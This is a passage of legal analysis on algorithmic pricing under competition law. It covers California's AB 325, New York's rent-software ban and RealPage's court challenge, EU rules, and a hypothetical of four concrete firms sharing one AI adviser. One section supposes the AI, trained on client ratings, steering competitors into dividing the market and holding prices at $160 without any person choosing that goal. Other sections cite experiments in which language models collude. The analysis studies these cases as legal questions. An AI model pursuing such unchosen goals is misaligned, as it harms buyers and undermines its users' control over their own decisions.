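In most of the rent and hotel cases, the hard part was proving that competitors had agreed with each other. In October 2025 two American states changed their competition laws to address this. California made it easier to start a lawsuit over such an agreement, whatever the product. New York's law applied only to housing, but a landlord could break it by following software that pooled several landlords' data, even without any agreement with the others. A federal judge has since blocked that part of the law.

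### What California forbids

California's main competition law, the Cartwright Act of 1907, bans price-fixing much as the Sherman Act does. Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325) added two offences to it. The governor signed the bill on 6 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

Both offences involve a "common pricing algorithm". The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025) reproduces, defines this as any methodology that at least two persons share and that uses competitors' data to recommend or otherwise influence prices or commercial terms. The methodology need not involve AI or even a computer, so a printed price guide that two garages consult might qualify. The competitors' data can be public. Prices include wages, and commercial terms include how much a firm produces.

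The first offence is to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. This was already illegal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), a staff analysis of a June draft, acknowledges this and describes the purpose as clarity.

The second offence is new and does not require a conspiracy. A person who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm may not coerce someone else into adopting a price or term that the algorithm recommends. The law does not define coercion, but the committee's staff understood it as imposing negative consequences on someone who refuses, such as a financial penalty or a lower place in search results.

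Suppose an app takes orders for five bakeries, looks at all their prices and recommends $4 a loaf. One bakery charges $3.50 instead, and the app moves it to the last page of the search results. The bakery probably has a coercion claim against the app's owner, even though the bakeries never agreed on anything. If the app lists bakeries fairly regardless of their prices, there is no coercion, and a claimant has to prove a conspiracy.

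Some real products are harder to classify. RealPage made managers justify each refusal in writing, and Cendyn allegedly scored hotels on how often they overrode a recommended rate. A judge could see these practices as penalties or as ordinary customer management.

Business groups objected that coercion "is not an antitrust concept", and that they knew of no developer that had forced anyone to follow an algorithm. They were wrong on the first point, at least in California, where a 1982 appeals ruling cited in the committee's analysis held that a supplier can form an illegal combination with its dealers by coercing them. Their second point was stronger, since RealPage's clients rejected more than half of its recommendations.

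### The bans that California dropped

An earlier version of AB 325, published by the California Legislature (2025), would have banned any pricing algorithm that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with nonpublic competitor data". A claimant would not have needed to prove a conspiracy. The drafters said the ban restated existing law. That is doubtful, because American judges have mostly treated the exchange of private data as evidence of an agreement rather than as automatically illegal.

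California lawmakers removed the ban before the final vote. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) interprets this as a sign that legislators feared discouraging innovation. The June draft would still have made a firm liable if it used a common algorithm and "should know" it was taking part in a price-fixing scheme, but legislators dropped that provision too. The Lithuanian Competition Council had argued for a similar duty of care in the Eturas case.

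Another California bill, SB 52, would have banned supplying a rental pricing algorithm to two or more people with the intent that competing landlords use it. The ban would have applied regardless of what data the algorithm used. The bill was before an Assembly committee in July 2025.

In the press release *California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), the office of the bill's author, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, promised that the final version had safe harbours for small businesses and consumers who use such tools unknowingly. The final text exempts end consumers but has no separate exemption for small businesses. A small shop that innocently buys such software is instead protected because it has not joined a conspiracy or coerced anyone.

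### An easier start for lawsuits

AB 325 also changed what a complaint must contain in every Cartwright Act case, whether or not the case involves an algorithm. The complaint must include facts that make an agreement plausible, but it need not include facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action".

The committee's staff said the aim was to keep a federal rule out of California cases. The Supreme Court set that rule in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), which held that a complaint about parallel conduct must also give some reason to suspect an earlier agreement. Federal judges usually look for "plus factors", which are facts beyond the parallel conduct that suggest an agreement.

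If hotels in Los Angeles bought the same pricing program and their rates rose together while their rooms emptied, guests might sue them for price-fixing. In federal court, the hotels would argue that each could have made these decisions alone, and the guests would need plus factors to rebut this. In a California state court, the guests would not have to rule out that the hotels acted independently, but they would still need enough facts to make an agreement plausible. It is hard to say how often the new standard would change the result.

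Lawyers at Morgan Lewis wrote that federal claimants generally have to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. If they are right, California's change is large, but the committee describes a milder federal rule. In the Atlantic City case, a trial judge applied the federal rule and dismissed the guests' complaint in 2024, and the guests met that rule only on appeal in 2026. Federal judges normally apply federal standards even to complaints that rely on state law, so defendants who can get a case moved to federal court may avoid California's easier test.

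*AB 325 and SB 763*, by Ziser Smith, a lawyer at Davis Polk, summarised the bill as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". That is about right, apart from the coercion offence. The lower standard could still matter a lot, because a claimant whose case survives a motion to dismiss can demand the defendants' internal documents. The government's strongest evidence against RealPage came from such documents.

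The bill's sponsors, three groups that campaign on economic policy and technology, argued that software lets firms coordinate covertly and that claimants faced an "extremely high bar". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies predicted that businesses would give up useful software for fear of being sued. They thought small firms would suffer most, because small firms rely on such tools to compete with larger companies that have more data.

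A companion bill, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine from $1 million to $6 million for a company and from $250,000 to $1 million for a person, or twice the gain or loss if that is more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. State enforcers can also seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Customers could already sue for three times their losses, even if they bought through a middleman.

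### New York's "coordinating function"

On 16 October 2025, New York's governor signed the first statewide ban on using pricing algorithms to set rents, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive (2026). Jersey City, Providence, Philadelphia, Minneapolis, San Francisco and Seattle had already passed similar bans. The state law took effect on 15 December, as the law firm HSF Kramer confirms in *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025).

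The law covers software that performs a "coordinating function". In the bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), this means doing all of the following:

1. collecting past or current rents, supply levels, or lease end and renewal dates from two or more landlords or managers that are not under common ownership;
2. analysing that information by computer, which includes using it to train an algorithm;
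3. recommending rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

A landlord can safely use a program that works only from the landlord's own records. A program that also collects one competitor's records seems to meet the first condition. Software that calculates legal limits under rent control or affordable-housing programmes is exempt.

New York's law covers old data as well as current data. Courts usually consider historical data less harmful to competition, according to comments by Wilson Sonsini lawyers reported in Multifamily Dive. RealPage's federal settlement lets it train its models on competitors' records that are at least 12 months old, so a program could comply with the settlement and still perform a coordinating function under New York's law. The law also does not require the data to be private, but it is unclear whether a program that copies rents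 from public websites collects them "from" landlords.

The law has separate bans for landlords and for those who help them. A landlord may not set or adjust rents or other lease terms on the recommendation of such software. Doing so counts as an unlawful agreement in itself, so a claimant does not have to prove that the landlords agreed with one another. If the Durham apartment building were in Albany, the manager could break the law by accepting the $1,500 recommendation, even if no other landlord followed the software.

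The other ban applies to anyone who facilitates an agreement between landlords not to compete, "including by operating or licensing" software with a coordinating function. It is less clear what a claimant must prove under this ban. Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* interprets the law as prohibiting the operation or licensing of the software. A narrower reading would make a vendor liable only if the landlords actually agreed with each other.

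### What a landlord has to know

Both bans apply only to a person who acts "knowingly or with reckless disregard". The law does not define these words, but lawyers generally use "recklessness" to mean ignoring a serious risk one knows about.

It also does not specify what a landlord must know. The most sensible reading is that the landlord must know the software pools other landlords' data. If landlords only had to know that they were setting a rent, the requirement would exclude almost no one.

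On that reading, a landlord would find it hard to plead ignorance if the vendor had advertised its pooled records, as RealPage did. A landlord whose vendor had falsely promised not to use anyone else's data would probably not be liable. One that suspected the vendor was using others' data but avoided asking might be reckless. The Court of Justice left a similar question open in Eturas, but New York's wording makes deliberate ignorance riskier.

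Violations can lead to criminal and civil penalties under the Donnelly Act, the state's competition law, and injured tenants can sue for three times their losses.

### RealPage's free-speech challenge

RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, on 26 November 2025, before the law took effect. It called the law a "sweeping and unconstitutional ban on lawful speech", arguing that its software gives landlords information and advice. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), filed in December, asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued.

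James asked the judge in January to dismiss the suit. She argued that RealPage was trying to undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech, according to May (2026), in *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*.

The First Amendment does not protect the words conspirators use to fix prices. But New York's ban on landlords' use of shared pricing algorithms applies even without a conspiracy. In that case, the state is restricting advice that a company sells and a customer chooses to follow, which makes the free-speech argument against the ban stronger.

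On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni blocked the ban on landlords following the software's recommendations. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them. A state can restrict such speech if the law reasonably fits its goals. She thought RealPage was likely to show that this ban failed the test but called the decision a "close call". According to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, she considered the company only "marginally" likely to win.

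The order is preliminary and blocks only part of the law. The ban on facilitating an agreement remains, so its meaning now matters more. If the ban requires proof that landlords agreed with each other, it may add little to existing law on hub-and-spoke conspiracies.

James has asked the judge to reconsider (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*). By the end of October, RealPage was opposing that request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

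Devlin expects the reasoning to affect other laws that restrict pricing recommendations, whether those laws regulate vendors or the businesses that follow their advice. The city bans on rent software could be vulnerable for the same reason. California's law seems safer because it punishes conspiracy and coercion but leaves firms free to give or take advice.

### The European approach

European authorities can apply their general ban on concerted practices to shared software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors recognise that firms can exchange information indirectly through a third party, such as a service provider, an online tool or an algorithm. If several hotels send their private rates to one vendor, and know that it uses them to advise the others, they may be taking part in a concerted practice without speaking to each other. An authority would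 still have to prove what each hotel knew, as in Eturas. In Britain, the CMA could apply the same general ban it used against the poster sellers.

The Commission may also be turning to Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids firms from abusing a dominant position. Several firms can hold such a position collectively, even without an agreement. *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), published by the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, reports that guidelines adopted on 3 September treat shared pricing algorithms as possible evidence of collective dominance. That would be a significant step, but the source is weak. The guidelines concern conduct that excludes competitors, so they would not by themselves make it illegal for firms with a shared algorithm to charge high prices.

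### How the laws compare

| Rule | Agreement between competitors | Pooled nonpublic data | Knowledge | Prices covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, price-fixing | Required | Not required, but helps to prove an agreement | Firms must share a commitment | All |
| California, conspiracy | Required | Not required; public competitor data is enough | Firms must share a commitment | All, including wages |
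| California, coercion | Not required | Not required; public competitor data is enough | No separate test | All, including wages |
| New York, landlords (blocked) | Not required | Pooled data required, but it need not be private | Knowing or reckless | Rents |
| New York, facilitators | Unclear | Not clearly required; pooling software is the main example | Knowing or reckless | Rents |
| EU, Article 101 | A concerted practice is enough | Not required | Firms must knowingly cooperate | All |

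Critics object to the differences among these laws as much as to the individual rules. In *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, a commentary for the libertarian Reason Foundation, Terziev and Gulker (2026) argue that fragmented and vague legislation leaves vendors and users unsure how to avoid penalties. They also think that whether pricing software harms consumers depends on its data and goals. New York's treatment of old data supports their complaint about fragmentation, since a vendor could redesign its product to satisfy the Justice Department and still face legal risk selling it in New York.

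But a narrower law aimed only at private data would miss software that raises prices using public information, as the German petrol stations' programs may have done. California's definition covers such software, but using it may not be an offence. If two Californian petrol stations separately bought the same program, and it learned from public prices to match every price cut, neither station would have conspired with or coerced the other.

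## Whether one AI adviser to competing firms would break the law

Lawmakers and judges have dealt mostly with software built to set prices. A general AI adviser is harder to classify because executives can ask it about anything and may not think of it as pricing software.

Suppose four companies sell ready-mixed concrete in one region. Concrete sets within hours, so builders have to buy it locally. They negotiate prices privately, and all four companies charge about $150 a cubic metre. The companies' executives separately ask the same AI system for advice. It recommends $160, and all four raise their prices. Builders pay the extra $10 regardless, but whether the companies broke the law depends on what their executives agreed and knew.

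| Version | Section 1 (US) | Article 101 (EU) | California | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms agree to follow the AI | Illegal per se | Illegal | Illegal | A promise between competitors |
| The AI pools their confidential data | Probably illegal if they know and rely on each other | Probably illegal if they know | As Section 1, but easier to start a lawsuit | Whether the firms know of the pooling |
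| Each firm knows its rivals use the AI and relies on that | Probably legal, but disputed | Probably legal unless the AI reveals rivals' plans | As Section 1 | Whether anyone invited them to act together |
| Nobody knows, and the advice matches because the model is the same | Legal | Legal | Legal | No contact or common understanding |
| The AI steers all four towards a goal no person chose | Probably legal | Probably legal | Probably legal, unless someone punishes refusals | Whether any people knew and went along |

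New York's rent law would matter only if the four companies were landlords. A judge has blocked its ban on following the recommendations of shared software. The ban would have covered the pooled-data version and any other version in which the AI used several landlords' records.

### An agreement to follow the advice

If executives at four competing firms promise each other to charge whatever the AI recommends, they have fixed prices, even if they don't know the price in advance and one of them later charges a different price. Himes and Song (2023) argue that case law already treats competitors as colluding expressly if they agree on a pricing algorithm or adopt a common pricing agent. Their claim about a common agent has looked less secure since the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the Las Vegas hotels.

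It is less clear whether an agreement merely to use the same adviser would be illegal, because a judge would have to ask what the companies wanted the adviser for. *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2020) quotes a US government note to the OECD. If competitors sign separate contracts for a pricing algorithm with the "common understanding" that the others will use the identical one, that can be evidence of an illegal agreement. But if the four companies jointly bought an AI service to schedule their lorries, they would not be fixing prices.

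### Pooled data

Now suppose there was no dinner, but each company lets the AI read its order book, costs and quotations, and the AI uses all four companies' records to advise each of them. If the executives know this, each company is revealing its plans to competitors through an intermediary. In Europe that is probably a concerted practice. In the United States it helps to prove an agreement on prices, and the Third Circuit judges cited scholars who call information-sharing between competitors a "super plus factor". The US government can also challenge the exchange itself, as it did with RealPage.

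In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, the economist Harrington (2026) rejects a version of this argument that claimants often make, that no firm would give confidential data to its competitors' adviser unless the competitors did the same. He answers that a firm can benefit from the adviser's skill even if no competitor subscribes, and that it could not realistically work out a competitor's figures from the price recommended to it. This explains well why a firm might subscribe, but it is less convincing if the vendor advertised competitors' data as a reason to buy, because the firm then knew it was paying for an exchange of data. Harrington has worked for a defendant in a lawsuit about such a company, according to a disclosure in another of his papers.

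If the executives don't know about the pooling, they have probably done nothing illegal. A general chatbot may not pool anything. DLA Piper's *Algorithm to Advantage* points out that a language model in its standard configuration has fixed parameters and does not pass one user's information to a competitor in real time. That would change if the provider gave the model a database shared between clients. Training new versions on clients' conversations could have a similar effect, but more slowly. Broad statistics are safer, because court decisions such as *Mach v. Yardi* allow software to apply nationwide statistics to a company's own data, according to Today's General Counsel's *Decoding Algorithmic Price Fixing*.

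### Relying on competitors to use it too

Suppose the service keeps each company's data separate, but all four executives know their competitors use it. Each accepts the $160 recommendation partly because the others have probably received it too. Ezrachi and Stucke call it an "interesting issue" whether firms are liable if they deliberately but separately adopt the same algorithm, knowing it makes coordinated prices more likely.

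American law distinguishes between expecting competitors to do something and committing to do it with them. A concrete company that raises its price because it expects the others to follow is only colluding tacitly. Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling, that is true even if the company knows the others use the same software.

A 2016 case against Uber's chief executive shows how a claimant might get further. The judge found it plausible that drivers had signed up understanding that other drivers were agreeing to the same pricing algorithm, and that signing up would have been against their interests if each had acted alone. But Uber's drivers had to accept the app's fares to use it, whereas the concrete companies can ignore their adviser.

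The case would be much stronger if the AI told each executive, "Your three competitors use this service too, and they are moving to $160." Harrington gives a similar example of what could prove an agreement, in which the hub tells each firm that its algorithm will produce prices above the competitive level, encourages the firm to use those prices, and makes clear that it is telling the others the same. In Europe, the AI's statement would resemble the Eturas message about the discount cap. An executive who read it, raised no objection and charged $160 might be presumed to have joined a concerted practice.

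But a language model might have invented the claim about the other three. If only one executive received it, that executive may have wanted to collude but had nobody to collude with. If all four received it and acted on it, a court might find a common understanding even though the claim was false when the model made it.

### Advice that matches by accident

In this version, none of the executives knows what software the others use. The model gives them all the same answer because it processes similar questions in similar ways. The US government told the OECD that firms that adopt the same algorithm independently and unknowingly are unlikely to be liable, even if prices become more interdependent. The result is the same under Article 101, because the firms have had no contact, even indirectly.

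Lee concluded from the four-seller experiments that the tendency to collude is a property of the model, and that a single participant can determine a market's price level or stability. So a company might raise prices across its market just by choosing an adviser. If a newspaper then reported that all four concrete companies used the same adviser, they could probably keep using it, because knowing about each other's use probably wouldn't alone break the law either.

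It is unclear how often a vendor would want to raise its clients' prices without telling them. *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (Harrington, 2025) says that a vendor may have an incentive to do so. But in the model in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025), the vendor has no such incentive. It earns money from licence fees, and a firm will pay only for the extra profit it gets from subscribing. High average prices raise a subscriber's profit, but they also raise the profit of a firm that refuses to subscribe and undercuts everyone else, so they don't increase the fee the vendor can charge.

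The vendor in this model instead makes prices more sensitive to demand. Suppose companies that sell concrete and have good data would independently charge $160 in busy districts and $140 in an equal number of quiet ones. A vendor advising all of them might recommend $165 and $135, which leaves the average at $150. Each company is then tempted to undercut $165 and to charge more than $135, so the vendor threatens to stop serving companies that don't comply. In California that threat could be illegal coercion, even though average prices haven't risen.

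### A goal nobody chose

Suppose the AI's developer trained it to give advice that clients rate highly, and clients give high ratings when their profits rise. Without anyone intending it, the system's advice comes to raise the four companies' combined profits. It advises one company to leave the north of the region, another to leave the south, and all of them to hold their prices at $160, with a sensible business reason for each recommendation.

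If humans had planned this together, it would be a cartel that fixed prices and divided the market. Here the firms have only four separate contracts with a provider. The Ninth Circuit rejected a claim based on such contracts, but it did not decide the case of firms that give a third party binding control over their prices.

That exception could become important if the companies let the AI set prices automatically. The Third Circuit, quoting an earlier Supreme Court ruling, said antitrust law is meant to preserve "independent centers of decision-making", and the region would no longer have four of them. *Operational Agency (2026)*, a paper on tracing blame for what AI systems do, describes a similar difficulty in the RealPage litigation, where the claimants must prove a meeting of minds among landlords who allegedly ceded their pricing authority to a central AI.

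The problem would also exist with a human adviser, such as Bob in Ohlhausen's test. If Bob advised all four companies and secretly steered them towards higher prices, his clients would not have agreed to anything, and Bob could not form a cartel by himself. But an AI service could easily advise every company in a market on every decision without anyone finding it odd, which few human consultants could do.

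The legal position would change if the executives found out about the plan and went along with it together. If the provider wrote to all four explaining the pattern and they all carried on, European authorities would have a case much like Eturas.

### When an adviser is liable for its clients' cartel

Harrington notes that in American law the hub of a conspiracy is as liable as the spokes, including when the hub supplies a pricing algorithm. The Third Circuit did not think it mattered whether Cendyn's software was a hub, a conduit or a facilitating practice, as long as it helped competitors carry out an agreement.

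European law took longer to settle this. The leading case is *AC-Treuhand v Commission*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2015. AC-Treuhand was a Zurich consultancy that managed trade associations and processed market data. From 1993 to 2000 it also helped two cartels of makers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. It organised and attended the cartels' meetings, supplied the companies with sales data, and offered to mediate their disputes. The European Commission fined it €174,000 for each cartel.

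AC-Treuhand replied that it did not make or sell heat stabilisers. It argued that a cartel member gives up some of its own commercial freedom, and that a consultancy has none to give up in a market where it doesn't compete. It also said that it could not have foreseen a fine, because before December 2003 the Commission had never held a consultancy liable for serving a cartel. The court's adviser, Advocate General Nils Wahl, agreed that such a firm could not be liable, according to Lexgo's *Advocate General Wahl issues opinion on liability of cartel facilitators*.

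The judges disagreed with Wahl. They found nothing in the treaty that limits the ban to companies in the affected market, and thought such a limit would make the ban much less effective. AC-Treuhand had actively contributed to the cartels "in full knowledge of the relevant facts", and the purpose of its contracts was to help the cartels.

The Commission has to show that a participant meant to contribute to the common objectives. It must also show that the participant knew what the others were doing, or could reasonably have foreseen it and was prepared to take the risk.

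A specialised vendor that sells its software to competitors as a way to avoid price wars could meet this test if those competitors are colluding. The developer of a general chatbot with millions of users probably would not, because it would not know that four of them sell concrete in the same region. The developer could meet the test if a client or a journalist told it that a cartel was using the system and it continued to help.

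AC-Treuhand was liable for helping an existing cartel. If the AI's advice matches by accident or because the system pursues its own goal, the companies have not formed a cartel for the developer to assist. On this reasoning, the developer might escape liability even if it knew what the system was doing. An authority could argue that the developer's separate contracts with the companies restrict competition, since Article 101 also covers agreements between a supplier and its customers. It would then have to prove that the contracts, and not just the companies' reactions to one another, had that effect.

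### Whose knowledge and intent would count

An AI system is not a company or a person, so no competition authority can fine it. Courts would have to decide which of its acts, and how much of its apparent knowledge, to attribute to the companies that use it or to its developer. The OECD lists this among the open questions about AI in business.

The simplest approach is to treat the AI as a tool, like the software in the poster cartel, whose settings showed what the sellers had agreed. But this approach gives executives a reason to delegate to an AI. An executive who tells an AI to maximise profit and never asks how it does so may have no unlawful intention, unlike one who plans a cartel.

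A court could instead treat the AI like an employee, whose acts and knowledge usually count as the employer's. This works badly if competitors share the system, because everything it had learned would count as known to all four concrete companies. That could make them members of a conspiracy that no human knew about. Judges would surely hesitate to impose cartel penalties on that basis, and American prosecutors could hardly send the executives to prison for it.

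In a 2016 Latvian case, a contractor that prepared one company's bid for a public contract also prepared two competitors' bids. The European Court of Justice held that a company is liable for an independent contractor's collusion if it directed the contractor, knowingly joined in, or could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. An AI service is much like an outside contractor, so this test might well apply. An executive who had been told by an AI adviser that higher prices depended on competitors following the same advice would have trouble arguing that coordination was unforeseeable.

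The AI's written reasoning could therefore matter even if the AI has no intent in the legal sense. A note about avoiding a price war doesn't prove that the company wanted to avoid one, but if an executive read the note and approved the price, it is evidence of what the executive knew. Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) advises companies to consider how to document that they set prices independently. A written record would help an executive who had really considered the advice, but a company could also produce such records automatically.

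### The Federal Trade Commission's wider power

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair methods of competition". The section doesn't require an agreement, so some scholars have suggested using it against pricing algorithms that the Sherman Act doesn't reach.

The Commission's case against Amazon gives some idea of the law's limits. It alleges that a secret algorithm, Project Nessie, raised Amazon's prices where it predicted that other online shops would follow. In September 2024 a federal judge let the claim continue. According to *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026), the judge treated Nessie as the conduct of a single firm, which could violate Section 5 only if the firm had an anticompetitive purpose.

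The Commission would therefore have a weak case if the concrete companies' advice matched by accident, because nobody meant to raise prices. It would have a stronger case against a provider whose staff discovered that the system was steering competitors' prices and kept selling it because the clients were pleased. Builders who had overpaid could not sue under Section 5, because only the Commission can enforce it.

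American officials may soon say more about shared AI advisers. Between February and April 2026, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department asked for comments on possible new guidance for competitors that work together (Abbott 2026, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*).

### Proposals to widen the law

Ezrachi and Stucke set out the categories that most of this debate uses:

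- **Messenger:** people agree to collude, and software carries out the agreement.
- **Hub and Spoke:** competitors use a common intermediary, which helps them fix prices.
- **Tacit Collusion on Steroids**, also called Predictable Agent: each firm separately programs its software to follow price increases and punish cuts.
- **Digital Eye:** self-learning programs discover for themselves that it pays not to compete.

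They report broad consensus on the first two categories and disagreement about the others. A shared AI adviser does not fit neatly into one category. It is a common intermediary, but it might raise prices because of what it has learned, without anyone asking it to.

Using several advisers might not solve the problem. *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2024) describes rival software vendors that tacitly collude. If two of the concrete companies used one AI and two used another, the two systems could still learn to follow each other's prices. This could make tacit collusion possible even in markets with many sellers, because only the few vendors need to coordinate. Ezrachi and Stucke conclude that governments must update competition law. They show that such alignment is possible, but not how common it is.

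Sethi wants judges to reinterpret the existing law instead. Courts tolerate tacit collusion partly because it is hard to prove and remedy. Sethi argues that software removes both obstacles, because experts can test how it behaves and a judge can order a firm to stop using a harmful feature. Sethi would therefore treat using a collusive algorithm as an unlawful "tacit agreement", even without shared intent or private data.

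The tests would depend on the software. Experts would read the code of a simple program to look for rules that reward high prices and punish low ones. They would run a self-learning program in a simulated market. For a shared service, they would check whether its clients' average price rises as more competitors sign up.

This would be harder with a general AI adviser. Its code contains no pricing rule to read, and Fish and colleagues found that small changes in instructions can alter its prices. A simulation might therefore show collusion under one set of instructions but not another. It is also unclear what a judge should order the provider to change, since telling models not to collude has had mixed results in experiments.

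Harrington would use a similar adoption test, but as evidence of an ordinary agreement. Suppose the AI's clients charge $151 on average when only one concrete company uses it, $154 when two do, and $160 when all four do. Harrington's economic models predict this pattern if the firms agreed to adopt the algorithm. Without an agreement, the average should stay at about $151. *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, published in *Economic Policy*, suggests combining the test with other evidence to prove a breach of Article 101.

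Relying on this test alone is dangerous, because margins in the German petrol study rose with the adoption of pricing algorithms although nobody found an agreement. The test can detect harm without showing that the firms agreed to anything, so it may support Sethi's proposal better than Harrington's.

MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, think the focus on collusion is too narrow. They argue that a single firm with a better algorithm can raise prices even in a competitive market. If so, no definition of "agreement" would be wide enough to cover this, and governments would need to regulate the algorithms themselves.

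### The case for leaving the law alone

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* in the Atlantic City case argues that subscribing to the same software does not imply an agreement, and that automating a lawful activity does not make it unlawful. The Cato Institute (2026) stresses that algorithms make prices more responsive and accurate, which guides investment to where it is most productive. A broad ban could remove these benefits in markets where the software does no harm. Harrington finds current law inadequate, but he says some proposed remedies also ignore the software's benefits and may not prevent the harm.

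Other sceptics doubt that algorithms can collude without help. Ulrich Schwalbe, Thibault Schrepel, and Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis argued between 2017 and 2019 that collusion is hard to sustain without communication, especially with three or more sellers. If firms have to communicate, existing law can deal with them. Ezrachi and Stucke reply that courts and authorities have seen lasting tacit collusion in ordinary markets with no sign of communication.

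Experiments with language models, including Lee's, have since weakened the sceptics' case. The sceptics may still be right about most real markets, which are more complex than the experiments and have human managers.

Adam Cella, a lawyer for the antitrust subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, suggested in remarks reported by MLex (2026) that companies' self-interest will ensure they know when their tools are colluding. They may well know, but self-interest gives them little reason to stop collusion that is profitable and may be legal.

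### Investment, hiring, suppliers and lobbying

The concrete companies' executives would probably ask the AI about much more than prices. Many of these other decisions can also break competition law, but only if the companies coordinate them.

Competitors may not agree to limit production or divide up territory, and Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that limit investment. But suppose each company asks whether to build a new plant, and the AI advises all four to wait. The region stays short of concrete and prices rise, although the companies haven't agreed to anything. Advising one company to wait might also prevent waste, if two were about to build plants and the region needed only one. Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI Agreements Beyond Price Fixing* warns that firms using the same forecasting tool may separately move into underserved areas and leave those where their rivals are concentrated.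 An investigator could mistake this for an agreement to divide the market.

Companies can break competition law by agreeing on wages or agreeing not to hire each other's workers, just as they can by fixing prices. This can apply even if they sell different products, since a concrete company and a supermarket may compete for the same lorry drivers. An AI adviser could therefore affect pay across a whole town. If all the employers followed its advice to use the same hiring test, an applicant who failed at one company would fail at all of them. That could harm the applicant in a way that competition law largely doesn't address.

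Similar rules apply to buying supplies. The four companies may not secretly agree on what to pay for cement. If they separately follow the AI's advice to buy from the same quarry, they are probably acting legally, even if the other quarries close and the whole region comes to depend on one.

Lobbying is mostly outside American antitrust law even when competitors openly agree on it. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railway companies had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. Companies lose this protection if the campaign is a sham, for example if they file baseless objections just to delay a competitor. The four concrete executives could therefore meet, agree to follow the AI's lobbying plan word for word, and ask the state for licensing rules that keep new concrete companies out. If the state adopted the rules, builders might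 pay more than $160.

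## Whether coordination through one AI adviser would be noticed

The legal position of the four concrete companies depends mostly on what their executives knew and promised one another. No authority will ask about that until somebody suspects coordination, and the people who raised suspicions in the earlier cases were very different from one another.

### How the earlier cases came to light

| Case | Who noticed first | What they had | How long it had run | Did it take someone who knew? |
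|---|---|---|---|---|
| British posters | GB eye, a member of the cartel | Emails and software settings | Over four years | Yes |
| American posters | Unknown, possibly Topkins's employer | Unknown | About five months, as charged | Unknown |
| Eturas | 700LT, one of the travel agencies | Access to the system and its messages | Seven months, as the Council found | Yes |
| RealPage | ProPublica's reporters | Advertising and executives' remarks | At least four years | No |
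| Casino hotels | Guests' lawyers | Cendyn's marketing and room statistics | About five years in Atlantic City, as alleged | No |
| German petrol | Four economists | A public record of every price | About four years | No |

Outsiders found the last three cases, none of which has yet produced a finding that competitors agreed on prices. But the two insiders could show an authority how the scheme worked and who had taken part.

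The outsiders also had unusual help. RealPage and Cendyn advertised what their software did, and German law requires petrol stations to publish their prices. Outsiders might have neither advantage with a general AI adviser. The table is biased because it contains only conduct that somebody noticed.

### When somebody inside knows

If the concrete executives promised each other to follow the AI, leniency programs would work much as they do in any cartel. If the AI pooled their order books, an executive might know this and still see nothing to report, as many landlords apparently did with RealPage. If the AI gave them matching advice by accident, nobody could come forward.

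The same limit applies to the rewards the US Justice Department has offered since July 2025. The department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* requires an informant to volunteer original information that leads to a criminal fine or other recovery of at least $1 million. The reward is normally 15% to 30% of that sum, but the department can decide not to pay.

The first whistleblower award, of $1 million, came on 29 January 2026, and there seem to have been none since. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* describes the case. EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used cars, bought another auction site in 2020 and did not immediately stop a bid-rigging scheme there. Employees of that site let people at a second company see other bidders' confidential information, and the two groups agreed on the most they would pay for certain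 cars. They also commissioned software that placed fake bids in the names of real dealers. EBLOCK agreed to pay a fine of $3.28 million, so the informant's award was about 30% of the fine.

Someone at a concrete company or an AI developer might find it harder to qualify. The programme mainly covers crimes such as price-fixing, bid-rigging and market-sharing agreements, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon. An engineer who found that a model was steering competitors towards high prices without their knowledge would probably have no such crime to report. The $1 million threshold also excludes small cartels. The American poster prosecutions led to only $70,000 in known fines, so an informant in those cases would have earned nothing.

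The programme also nominally covers only crimes that affect the Postal Service. The conspirators in the car dealers' case had sent some documents by post, whereas a conversation with an AI involves no mail. This may matter little in practice, since Arnold & Porter expects officials to interpret the condition generously (*Check Is in the Mail*, 2026). The firm also reports a "frenzy" of potential informants at the department.

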